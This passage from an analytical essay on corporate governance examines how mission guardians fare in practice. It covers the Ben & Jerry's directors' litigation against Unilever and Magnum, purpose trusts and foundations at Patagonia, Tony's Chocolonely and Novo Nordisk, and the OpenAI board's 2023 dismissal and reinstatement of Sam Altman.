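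Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a joint court filing by the company's charity and the directors, credits the directors with using these powers to prevent the closure of a Vermont factory and resist cheaper ingredients. It also quotes Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, on the permanence of the arrangement: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

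The sale contract let different people enforce different promises, and it named nobody outside the signing companies to enforce the most important ones. Two directors therefore had much less power than Food Online (2000) reported at the time of the sale. It said they could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if Unilever broke the agreement.

| Promise | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Independent directors choose their successors, and the parent cannot remove them on its own initiative | Any director sitting just before the breach; for appointments, also a nominee denied a seat |
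| Protections for jobs, benefits, wages and operations in Vermont, and a $5 million venture fund | Two named directors, acting together |
| A single payment of at least $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | The Foundation |
| The board's responsibility for the mission | Ben & Jerry's itself |
| The board's veto over products, marketing and licensing | Ben & Jerry's itself |
| Consultation before the parent removes the chief executive | Ben & Jerry's itself |
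| Yearly charitable contributions | Ben & Jerry's itself |

Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and appointed its chief executive. Unless the independent directors could sue in the company's name, only people Unilever controlled could enforce the last four promises against Unilever.

### The sale of the Israeli business

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, citing human rights. The directors say that Unilever supported the decision at first. Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel for decades, sued over the loss of his licence, and a group of investors sued Unilever, alleging that it had misled them about the decision. In 2022 Unilever transferred the Israeli business to Zinger, with the right to use the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic, so that sales could continue.

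The board voted five to two to sue, with both Unilever appointees against, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal. Both sides could cite the agreement. The board could block licensing of the trademark, but this veto applied to actions by the chief executive, and here the parent itself had acted. Unilever could also call the sale an operational matter. In August a judge declined to halt the sale while the case continued, according to Legal Insurrection (2022), a conservative legal blog.

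The two sides settled that December, and the sale stood. In return, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to seek its approval, not just its opinion, on decisions affecting the mission or the brand. Unilever also promised $5 million to organisations that the board's chair would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. A later amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. The board now had more formal authority than in 2000, but the directors would have to go back to court if Unilever broke the settlement.

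### Gaza, Trump and the chief executive

The directors sued Unilever again in November 2024. They alleged that in December 2023 it had blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, threatening to dismantle the board and sue its members, and had then blocked three more statements about Gaza within six months. They later added that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream division, had stopped a post planned for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The post dealt with the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and the climate, and they said he objected because it named Trump. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's.

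The parent argued that the statements were plainly partisan and fell outside the board's limited role, but the directors have the better argument about what the mission covers. In the parent's favour, the charter calls the mission "progressive, nonpartisan", and the list of priorities attached to the 2000 agreement is mostly about packaging, farming, suppliers and charity. But the list was only illustrative, and the agreement allowed the mission to evolve. The charter also commits the company to seeking peaceful ways to achieve peace and justice. Ben & Jerry's had sold a "Peace Pop" in 1988 to protest against military spending, and in 2018, under Unilever's ownership, it launched a flavour called Pecan Resist to oppose Trump's policies.

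The independent board has a weaker argument about its power to publish. The 2000 veto let it stop the chief executive from approving marketing it disliked, but did not let it make the company speak when the parent wanted silence. For that power, the board relies partly on the 2022 settlement.

Unilever also had a commercial reason for caution. According to court papers quoted in BakeryAndSnacks' *Unilever slams Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (2025), it refused to fund some of the organisations the chair had picked, which included Human Rights Watch, because it feared that appearing to take sides over Gaza would revive the earlier backlash. It faced pressure from the other side too, as Unilever and other companies had lost sales in Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia, where people were angry about Western support for Israel (Fortune, 2024). A parent with hundreds of brands bears financial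 costs from one brand's politics, and that brand's own board has little reason to consider them.

In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it would replace the chief executive, David Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for more than 30 years, and gave the directors four days to respond. They say that Unilever made the decision before the committee it was supposed to consult existed, and that it withheld the documents they needed. In its memorandum, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation quotes a performance review criticising Stever for having "repeatedly acquiesced" to the board, and alleges that a senior Unilever executive had told him to limit the board's access to managers. Unilever says that it tried to consult the directors but they refused to engage, and that Stever resigned voluntarily.

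Even if the directors are right about all of this, the agreement entitled them only to a proper consultation, after which Unilever could still have replaced Stever. A chief executive who knew this would have had good reason to side with Unilever in most disputes with the board.

### The Foundation's money

The 2000 agreement required Ben & Jerry's to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, rising with inflation and sales, and let the board decide how much of it went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Over 24 years the Foundation received more than $68 million. After the directors expanded their lawsuit, Unilever ordered the first audit of the Foundation in those 24 years and held back most of a payment due in May 2025. The directors call the audit a pretext. They say it found no wrongdoing and Unilever has never shown them the report.

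The parent has a stronger case here than on most other points. After the first ten years, the agreement guaranteed the contributions only while the Foundation's work remained "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". It also barred the trustees from disparaging the company and gave Unilever a say over new trustees. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, was also a trustee of the Foundation, so she sat on both the body that allocated the money and the body that received it. A funder could reasonably want an outside check on that arrangement. It is harder to justify conducting the first one during a lawsuit and, as the directors allege, threatening future funding unless Mittal left the Foundation.

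In December 2025 the new parent, Magnum, asked for further changes, including term limits for trustees and restrictions on their criticism of the company. By July 2026 the Foundation was warning that it might not be able to keep operating, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

### New rules for sitting directors

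Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company on 6 December 2025, keeping a stake of just under 20 per cent. Magnum, based in Amsterdam, became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. According to the directors, Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change the brand's unusual governance.

About a week later, Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, lost her seat at once, and two other long-serving directors had to leave by the end of the year. Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reported that three more directors had until 23 December to complete training, accept the new rules and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge". Magnum denied threatening them, according to iTiger's *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment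 of New Director*.

The independent directors had meanwhile chosen Chris Miller, the company's former head of social mission, to join them. They say Magnum's chief executive called this "excellent news", then reversed himself days later under by-laws the company had amended after the appointment. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by 23 January, leaving two with links to the parent.

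Magnum said it aimed to align principles and policies across its business (Bradshaw, 2025, *Ben & Jerry's board pushes back against Magnum's removal of chair and directors*). There is a reasonable case for renewing the board. The independent directors chose their own successors and could serve indefinitely, and nobody outside the group could remove them. Nine years is also a common benchmark in Europe. Britain's corporate governance code, for example, treats longer service as a possible reason to doubt a director's independence. The 2000 agreement already required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct.

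But if Magnum had only wanted new directors, it could have applied the limit to future appointments, or asked the directors to pick successors over a year or two. Instead, it applied the limit retroactively to people who were suing it. The directors argue that disqualifying someone amounts to removing them, which the agreement forbids unless a majority of the directors requests it in writing, and that a company cannot use its by-laws to escape a contract. Magnum replies that it amended the by-laws properly, that the changes mostly put existing requirements in writing, and that the directors gave up their right to object.

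Amending the agreement appears to require the approval of Ben & Jerry's own board, so whoever controls its seats might be able to agree with the parent to reduce the board's powers. But changing the rules on appointing and removing directors would also require the consent of those entitled to enforce them.

Magnum had also declared Mittal unfit to serve after an investigation that Unilever began. According to the directors' reply, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), the complaints included her objection to a voluntary interview during the audit and a breach of confidentiality for revealing that Unilever had threatened the former chief executive. In March she sued Unilever for defamation. She alleges that the company threatened to say publicly that she was leaving over financial misconduct unless she left voluntarily, according to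 Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026).

### The August 2026 ruling and the new board

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither they nor the Foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. Inklebarger (2026) reported in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* that Castel acknowledged the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue. But Castel found that the agreement listed all the board's powers, and that suing in the company's name was not among them.

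The directors had warned that this reading would make Unilever's promises illusory, because only Unilever, or a chief executive it had appointed, could then sue Unilever. Shareholders can usually solve this problem with a derivative suit, but Unilever held all the shares. Castel decided that the directors could not bring the company's complaints on its behalf, and left open whether Unilever had silenced the company or consulted properly about Stever. The board's authority over the mission, its veto and its right to consultation therefore depended in practice on Unilever's willingness to honour them. For two decades Unilever largely did, perhaps because the board had not yet made a decision so damaging to it.

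Two kinds of promise proved more enforceable. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, which is consistent with their individual right under the 2000 agreement to contest removals. They can also sue in their own right over missed payments under the 2022 settlement. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) lists the disputed sums as $2.5 million due to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for Palestinian almond farmers. Both surviving claims concern facts a court can check without interpreting a social mission, such as whether a director was removed or a payment arrived.

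Magnum welcomed the ruling and said the brand was thriving. Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company would keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In September Magnum accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). She says the companies have vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. They are asking a San Francisco court to dismiss her suit.

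Ben & Jerry's again has independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reported on 31 August that the company had named three, with experience in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech. The 2000 agreement has no rule for choosing independent directors when none remain to nominate their successors. In January the ousted directors went to court to challenge Magnum's plan to appoint new ones, Marrow (2026) reported for Reuters. If Magnum did choose the three, they may care about the mission as much as their predecessors did, but they have seen directors who sued the parent lose their seats. If the court strikes down the eligibility rules, the former directors may have a claim to their old seats.

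## Trusts and foundations that hold the votes: Patagonia, Tony's Chocolonely and Novo Nordisk

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's depended on promises from a parent company that held all the shares. A founder can avoid that weakness by giving the votes to a guardian body. At Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing, a trust holds every voting share. A Danish foundation controls most of the votes at the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Tony's Chocolonely, a Dutch chocolate company, has given a foundation a narrower power through a special share that lets it block changes to the company's mission.

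### Votes without profits

A company can use different classes of shares to separate votes from profits. Suppose it has 100 shares with equal claims on profits, of which 25 carry ten votes each and 75 carry one. Whoever holds the 25 shares has 250 of the 325 votes, or 77 per cent, but receives only a quarter of the dividends. A company can also give one class all the votes.

High-vote shares protect a founder from being outvoted, but the founder can still sell them or leave them to heirs with other priorities. A trust addresses this problem by giving the votes to trustees, who have a fiduciary duty to use them for a set purpose and cannot sell their position. *Protecting Corporate Values* (Ho and Harding, 2025) points out that shareholders generally owe no fiduciary duties when they vote to change a company's constitution. A mission in the charter therefore lasts only as long as successive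 shareholders want it to, even in a public benefit corporation.

### What the Chouinard family gave away

Yvon Chouinard, the climber who founded Patagonia, was furious when Forbes listed him as a billionaire in 2017. According to *How Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard decided to give away his billions* (Gelles, 2025), he eventually threatened to find a buyer by cold-calling other people on the list. He had long ruled out taking the company public because he thought it would force Patagonia to maximise profits. An outside adviser, Dan Mosley, suggested a purpose trust. People had mostly used such trusts for small tasks, such as looking after a pet when its owner died or maintaining a cemetery plot.

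In 2022 the Chouinard family gave away all its shares in Patagonia, worth about $3 billion. The voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The non-voting shares, the other 98 per cent, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental causes and can also support political candidates. The trust approves Patagonia's directors and any change to the company's charter, which includes its stated purpose and its commitment to give 1 per cent of sales to environmental groups.

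Holdfast receives whatever profit the company does not reinvest or set aside for emergencies. Patagonia expected this to be about $100 million a year. According to FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report*, it had transferred $180 million by November 2025, which is less than $60 million a year. The estimate depended on how well the business did, so the shortfall is not evidence of bad faith. But Holdfast, which owns nearly all of the company, cannot vote for directors who would pay it more.

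The family still has a great deal of control. *Earth Is Now Our Only Shareholder* (Chouinard, 2022) explains that family members elect and oversee the trust's leadership, sit on Patagonia's board and guide Holdfast's philanthropy. *Set It in Stone* (Lu, 2024) notes that they also personally approve many of Holdfast's gifts. Fortune (2022) objected that the Chouinards had given away profits and kept the company. That fairly describes who runs Patagonia, but the family can no longer sell the business or live on its dividends, and those rights make up most of a $3 billion holding's value to an ordinary owner.

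The Earth is a shareholder only figuratively. One family chooses the people who exercise its supposed votes, and the trust is meant to protect the company's values as the founder understood them. A trust could have a broader group of overseers. Lu's example is the Organically Grown Company, whose trust committee includes farmers, employees, customers, investors and community allies. Chouinard was wary of sharing control even with his staff. Brakman Reiser (2025), in *The Dirtbag Billionaire and the Purpose Trust*, recounts that he dismissed both an employee share scheme and a cooperative as unworkable.

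### Who can enforce a purpose trust

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue a disloyal trustee, so Patagonia has named an independent "protector" to monitor and enforce the trust's purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again*. The trust can dismiss the chief executive if the company's board fails to do so. The protector's independence depends on who can appoint and remove them, but the company has published little about the trust's internal rules. Lu found neither the trustees' names nor the rules for choosing their successors.

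It is also unclear which state's law governs the trust. Ho and Harding describe it as an Oregon stewardship trust, a kind of purpose trust designed to own businesses, while Lu found no public statement of where the family set it up. Oregon's law is still useful for seeing how enforcement can work. Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Stewardship trust*, there are three separate roles:

- A stewardship committee of at least three people decides how to vote the shares.
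- A trustee carries out the committee's directions, but may refuse any that are manifestly contrary to the trust's terms or that the trustee knows would seriously breach a fiduciary duty.
- At least one enforcer protects the purpose, with the legal rights that a beneficiary would have. The committee must report to the enforcer at least once a year.

Nobody can be both an enforcer and a committee member. But unless the trust document provides otherwise, the committee can remove an enforcer "with or without cause" after giving notice. The committee and the enforcers can also change or end the trust if they all agree. A committee that wanted to abandon the purpose could therefore try to replace an enforcer who refused to agree. Its members would breach their duties by doing this for an improper reason, but someone would have to bring a case against them. A founder can prevent this by writing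 different rules into the trust.

Groff and Gary (2023), in *Patagonia, Purpose Trusts, and Stewardship Trusts*, think the main attraction of such a trust is that it is hard to change. Patagonia argues that its trust has no financial reason to drift from its purpose, because no individual benefits from it and it can never sell the stock. This removes the temptation to sell the company for profit, which is probably the greatest danger to a successful company with a mission. It does not stop managers from paying themselves too much or pursuing growth for its own sake.

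Brakman Reiser thinks Chouinard relied more on his faith in particular people than on the structure, and it is not clear what would hold their successors to his commitments. She also questions whether anyone should lock in a founder's values for ever. Charity law, by comparison, lets the living redirect a charity whose mission has become impossible or impracticable. Courts have some power to adapt trusts too, but the problem is serious for a body meant to serve later generations, because a purpose fixed in 2022 may be a poor guide to what people need in 2122, and those people will have no right to revise it.

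Patagonia published its first full impact report in November 2025. The company's head of communications called the report "a transparency tool, not a victory lap" (Patagonia, 2025). Outsiders can now judge Patagonia's environmental record more easily, but they have no vote in the company.

### The chocolate company's special share

Tony's Chocolonely aims to end child labour and illegal labour in the cocoa industry. Unlike Patagonia, it has ordinary investors. In 2023 they unanimously agreed to give an independent foundation a special share with no economic value, as the chief executive explained (Lamont, 2023). Three "mission guardians" oversee the foundation.

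The guardians can veto any change to the mission-related parts of the company's articles. These parts include the definition of the mission and five sourcing principles: buy traceable beans, pay farmers more, commit to them for the long term, train them and support their cooperatives. New owners who bought every ordinary share would still need the guardians' consent to change these clauses.

The veto does not cover how the company behaves while the clauses stay the same. *Tony's Mission Lock* sets out the weaker powers the guardians have to deal with that.

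| Event | What the guardians can do |
|---|---|
| Shareholders try to change the mission or sourcing principles | Refuse consent, which blocks the change |
| Managers appear to breach the mission in practice | Investigate and propose remedies, then publicise the problem, then go to court |
| Investors sell the company | Keep the special share and its veto under the new owners |
| Managers make ordinary commercial decisions | Nothing, unless they suspect a serious breach of the mission |

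The guardians can publicise a problem in two pages of the company's annual report and in full-page newspaper advertisements in its main markets. As a last resort, they can take the company to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a specialist court that can order an inquiry into a company and suspend or dismiss its directors. This right gives them a large advantage over the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who were told by a judge that they could not sue to enforce most of their powers.

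Even so, the mission could weaken without anyone amending the articles. Managers might pay farmers a smaller premium and argue that it was still a higher price. The guardians could not vote the decision down and would have to show that it was a breach. Cocoa farmers and employees can alert the guardians anonymously, so they depend less on managers for information. The company appointed the first three guardians itself, and one of them, Anne-Wil Dijkstra, is a former senior executive of the company. She knows better than an outsider where to look, but may have to judge policies she helped to design.

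### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Patagonia's trust and the special share at Tony's are too new to show whether such arrangements last. Foundations have owned companies in Northern Europe for much longer, and these foundations are especially common in Denmark. *Enterprise Foundations*, by Thomsen and Kavadis, lists Carlsberg, Bosch, Rolex and Ikea among the companies they own.

A Danish foundation of this kind has no owners. Its founder gives up the shares permanently, its board usually chooses its own successors, and a public authority supervises it. The foundation elects company directors, receives dividends and gives much of the money to charity. A founder in the United States would have trouble doing the same through a private foundation, because Congress limited such foundations' stakes in related companies in 1969 to stop families from using charities to keep control of their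 businesses. This is partly why Chouinard needed a purpose trust and a different kind of nonprofit.

Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly because their managers will become complacent. The foundation's board members don't get rich if the company succeeds, and investors can't remove them if it fails.

In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), the economist Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School tested this prediction with accounting data from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. He found that the foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those with private owners or dispersed shareholders. Later studies of profitability, growth and stock returns have generally found that foundation-owned companies do no worse than others on average.

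*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) examined whether foundations also make companies more patient. A working-paper version reported that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies and borrowed less. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment, and survived longer.

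These findings are good evidence that a company can operate for decades without a profit-seeking owner, but weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes the longer survival. Founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already successful, and a cautious founder may be more likely both to avoid debt and to set up a foundation. Managers can also stay for a long time either because the owner is patient or because nobody is willing to dismiss them.

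Survival also does not show that a company serves anyone outside it. A brewery that lasts 150 years may pay for a great deal of scientific research out of its dividends without treating later generations any better in its own operations. To show better treatment, the studies would need to measure outcomes such as pollution or product safety.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced the board

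Novo Nordisk makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns Novo Holdings, the company's main shareholder. High-vote shares give the Foundation 77 per cent of the votes, Asianet Newsable reported, though it holds little more than a quarter of the capital. Outside investors own the rest.

Mike Doustdar became the company's chief executive in August 2025, after competition had hurt sales of Wegovy in the United States and the share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The board then disagreed with the Foundation about how far to renew its membership. The directors wanted to add some new skills while keeping continuity, according to their statement in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), but the Foundation wanted a more extensive change. The directors concluded that, since the Foundation controlled most of the votes, they should call a meeting to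 elect a new board.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) announced its candidates for Novo Nordisk's board on 21 October. At the company's meeting on 14 November, Helge Lund, the chair, stepped down with the vice chair and five other directors (Novo Nordisk, 2025). According to the Deccan Herald, four directors elected by employees stayed, as did Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings. Kutay was therefore the only director previously elected by shareholders who kept a seat.

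Lars Rebien Sørensen, Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, became chair of the company while also chairing the Foundation. Novo Holdings announced that he had given up its chair to Lars Green, who also sits on the Foundation's board. BioSpace reported that Sørensen told investors he would stay for two or three years and that the Foundation did not want this kind of governance in future. His double role made the Foundation's control more direct but left fewer people in a position to question its judgement about the company.

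The Foundation's charitable purpose is hard to separate from its interests as an owner. Its articles give it two aims: to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies' business and research, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Rescuing a struggling drugmaker serves the first aim directly and the second through future dividends. The articles also forbid the Foundation to sell its high-vote shares, so, unlike an ordinary investor, it could not leave when it lost confidence in the board.

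Still, a controlling family worried about its fortune would probably have done much the same. The two sides disagreed about how quickly to change the company's leadership, and a better-run Novo Nordisk would benefit both investors and grant recipients. A clearer test of the Foundation's purpose would be a decision where investors' interests conflicted with those of people outside the company, such as whether to accept much lower profits to sell insulin more cheaply in poor countries. The events of 2025 show that a foundation can replace a board, but not that it would do so to protect outsiders at investors' expense.

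### Controllers that need investors' money

Patagonia's trust doesn't answer to outside investors. If the company stops selling a profitable product because it pollutes rivers, the immediate loss falls on Holdfast, which would have spent the money on the environment anyway. The company must still cover its costs and repay any lenders, but it can otherwise forgo profits for as long as the trust allows.

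This freedom slows growth. ACTEC Foundation's *Patagonia Purpose Trusts*, an interview with the law professor Susan Gary, describes how a trust-owned company can raise money without giving up votes, by borrowing or by selling non-voting preferred shares with a fixed dividend. This works best for a business with steady earnings, because lenders and non-voting shareholders usually want to be fairly sure of being paid.

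Novo Nordisk has many outside investors but does not depend on them for new money, because drug sales pay for most of its research and factories. Shareholders who dislike the Foundation's decisions can sell, which lowers the share price but takes no cash out of the company. The number of investors therefore matters less than whether the company needs them to invest again.

Suppose two companies each turn down a product that would have earned $30 million a year. One makes $100 million a year from its other products and needs to invest $50 million of that, so it can manage without the extra money. The other loses $100 million a year and will run out of cash within 12 months unless investors provide more. Even if those investors have no votes, they can refuse, or offer the money only if the company releases the product or weakens its guardian body.

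Investors can also limit a guardian's powers at the start. Tony's Chocolonely's investors kept control of the board and accepted a guardian's veto over the wording of the mission, which constrains them little while the business goes to plan. Some guardians, such as the trust that holds Anthropic's Class T share, have broader powers in a company that must keep raising capital. They have to consider how each use of those powers will affect the next round of investment.

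## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, which gave them far more legal power than the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had. But OpenAI, unlike Patagonia or Novo Nordisk, needed other people's money and computers to operate. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

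### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, which on any natural reading includes people not yet born. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The research turned out to need more computing than donations could pay for, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit and raised money from investors.

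*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how OpenAI was set up. The nonprofit wholly owned a small entity that had the right to manage the for-profit business. Investors and employees could share in the profits only up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first investors the cap was 100 times their money, so a stake of $10 million could return at most $1 billion.

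The directors owed their fiduciary duty to the mission. OpenAI stated on its website that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". It also warned investors in the company's operating agreement that the company might never make a profit, and that they would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation. Most of the directors were independent and held no stake in the company. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

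The directors appointed new directors themselves and decided whether to replace those who left. Altman had proposed something similar in an early email to Musk, with a group of five that included them both. He wrote that "the 5 of us would decide" when it was not obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world.

A member of the public who thought the directors were neglecting humanity could neither remove them nor sue them. Enforcing the directors' duties was up to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The closest to an exception was Musk, who had given OpenAI between $38 million and $44 million, according to GeekWire. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others, accusing them of betraying a charitable trust. By then he also ran a competitor, xAI. The case went to a jury in Oakland in 2026, which sided with OpenAI within two hours on 18 May, according to KTVU's *Live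 updates* (2026). The jurors did not have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, but most of the people involved had to give their accounts under oath.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The board shrank to six during 2023 as several directors left, including Reid Hoffman, whose investments in other AI companies risked a conflict of interest. The guardian board was therefore able to act against the chief executive partly because of which directors happened to have resigned.

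### From 16 to 22 November

Four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They were Sutskever and the three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, so a majority required all four votes.

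OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on Friday, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before it became public. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and his board seat but was supposed to keep his job, and he resigned the same day.

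By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and news reports suggested that the board was willing to have him back. Microsoft meanwhile prepared in case he did not return. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that within 24 hours the company had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues.

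On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision. It said Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but it still gave the staff no examples. The board also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Murati had spent the evening texting with Altman, who wanted to know why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back.

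On Monday 20 November, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees, by Fan and Nguyen's count, signed a letter to the board. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men, appointed new independent directors and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them. More signed later, and Field puts the total at over 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

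Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman and Brockman had their jobs back. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman had to accept an investigation into his conduct (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*).

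### Candour and safety

Toner testified that no single act led to the dismissal, although many people assumed at the time that the directors had discovered something dangerous. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that she described a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour. They also report that she learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. According to Field, the directors also complained about Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, a separate venture fund that he controlled until 2024. Fan and Nguyen cite reporting that he had no financial interest in it.

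McCauley testified that Altman resisted oversight and that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had joined the board in 2018 believing its structure could withstand pressure from investors. That structure, however, depended on managers keeping the directors informed.

Altman denies deceiving anyone. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had only been trying to make safe AI and distribute it to humanity, according to California Insider.

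The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. These findings call for some caution because the directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. But the finding on safety is consistent with much of what witnesses who criticised Altman have since said under oath. Murati, for example, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

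However, candour and safety are hard to separate completely. Murati also testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever, who had passed this allegation to the other directors, conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

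David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, argued that a nonprofit board could not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion assumed that the lawyers' version of events was true, but his general point is sound. Part-time directors cannot test a model themselves, so they need accurate information from managers to judge whether it is safe. A chief executive who misleads them about a safe model might also mislead them about a dangerous one.

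The directors probably dismissed Altman because they thought they could no longer oversee him, and they seem to have cared about oversight largely because of what OpenAI might build later. McCauley said the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". Nothing in the testimony shows the directors trying to stop a particular system, so the episode offers little evidence about what employees and investors would do if a board presented proof of a specific danger and refused to release a product.

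### A secret and hurried dismissal

Sutskever's evidence also supports the view that the directors handled a defensible decision badly. He had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. It began by alleging that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying and setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not check her claims with the other people they concerned, and said that doing so had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

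Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing message, because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. This fear was plausible, since Altman sat on the board and Brockman chaired it. That autumn Altman and Sutskever had also discussed removing Toner, who had published an article criticising OpenAI and praising its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever had at one point supported removing her.

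But secrecy before the vote does not explain the confusion afterwards. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear account of the board's reasons from its members, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board had told employees almost nothing that would counter this claim.

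The directors' most damaging mistake was probably to rely on Murati without making sure of her support. She had supplied much of the evidence and agreed to become interim chief executive, but within days she signed a letter calling the board incompetent. Toner testified that Murati wanted the directors to make the decision look legitimate and did not see, or did not want to see, that this depended on her. Murati never told her team that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal.

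A better prepared board would have had firsthand statements from several executives and an interim leader willing to defend the decision. It might then have kept the support of some employees, though probably not enough, when they had to choose between a popular chief executive and a board that had not explained its accusation against him. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the directors had thought much more about their right to dismiss Altman than about how he and his supporters could respond.

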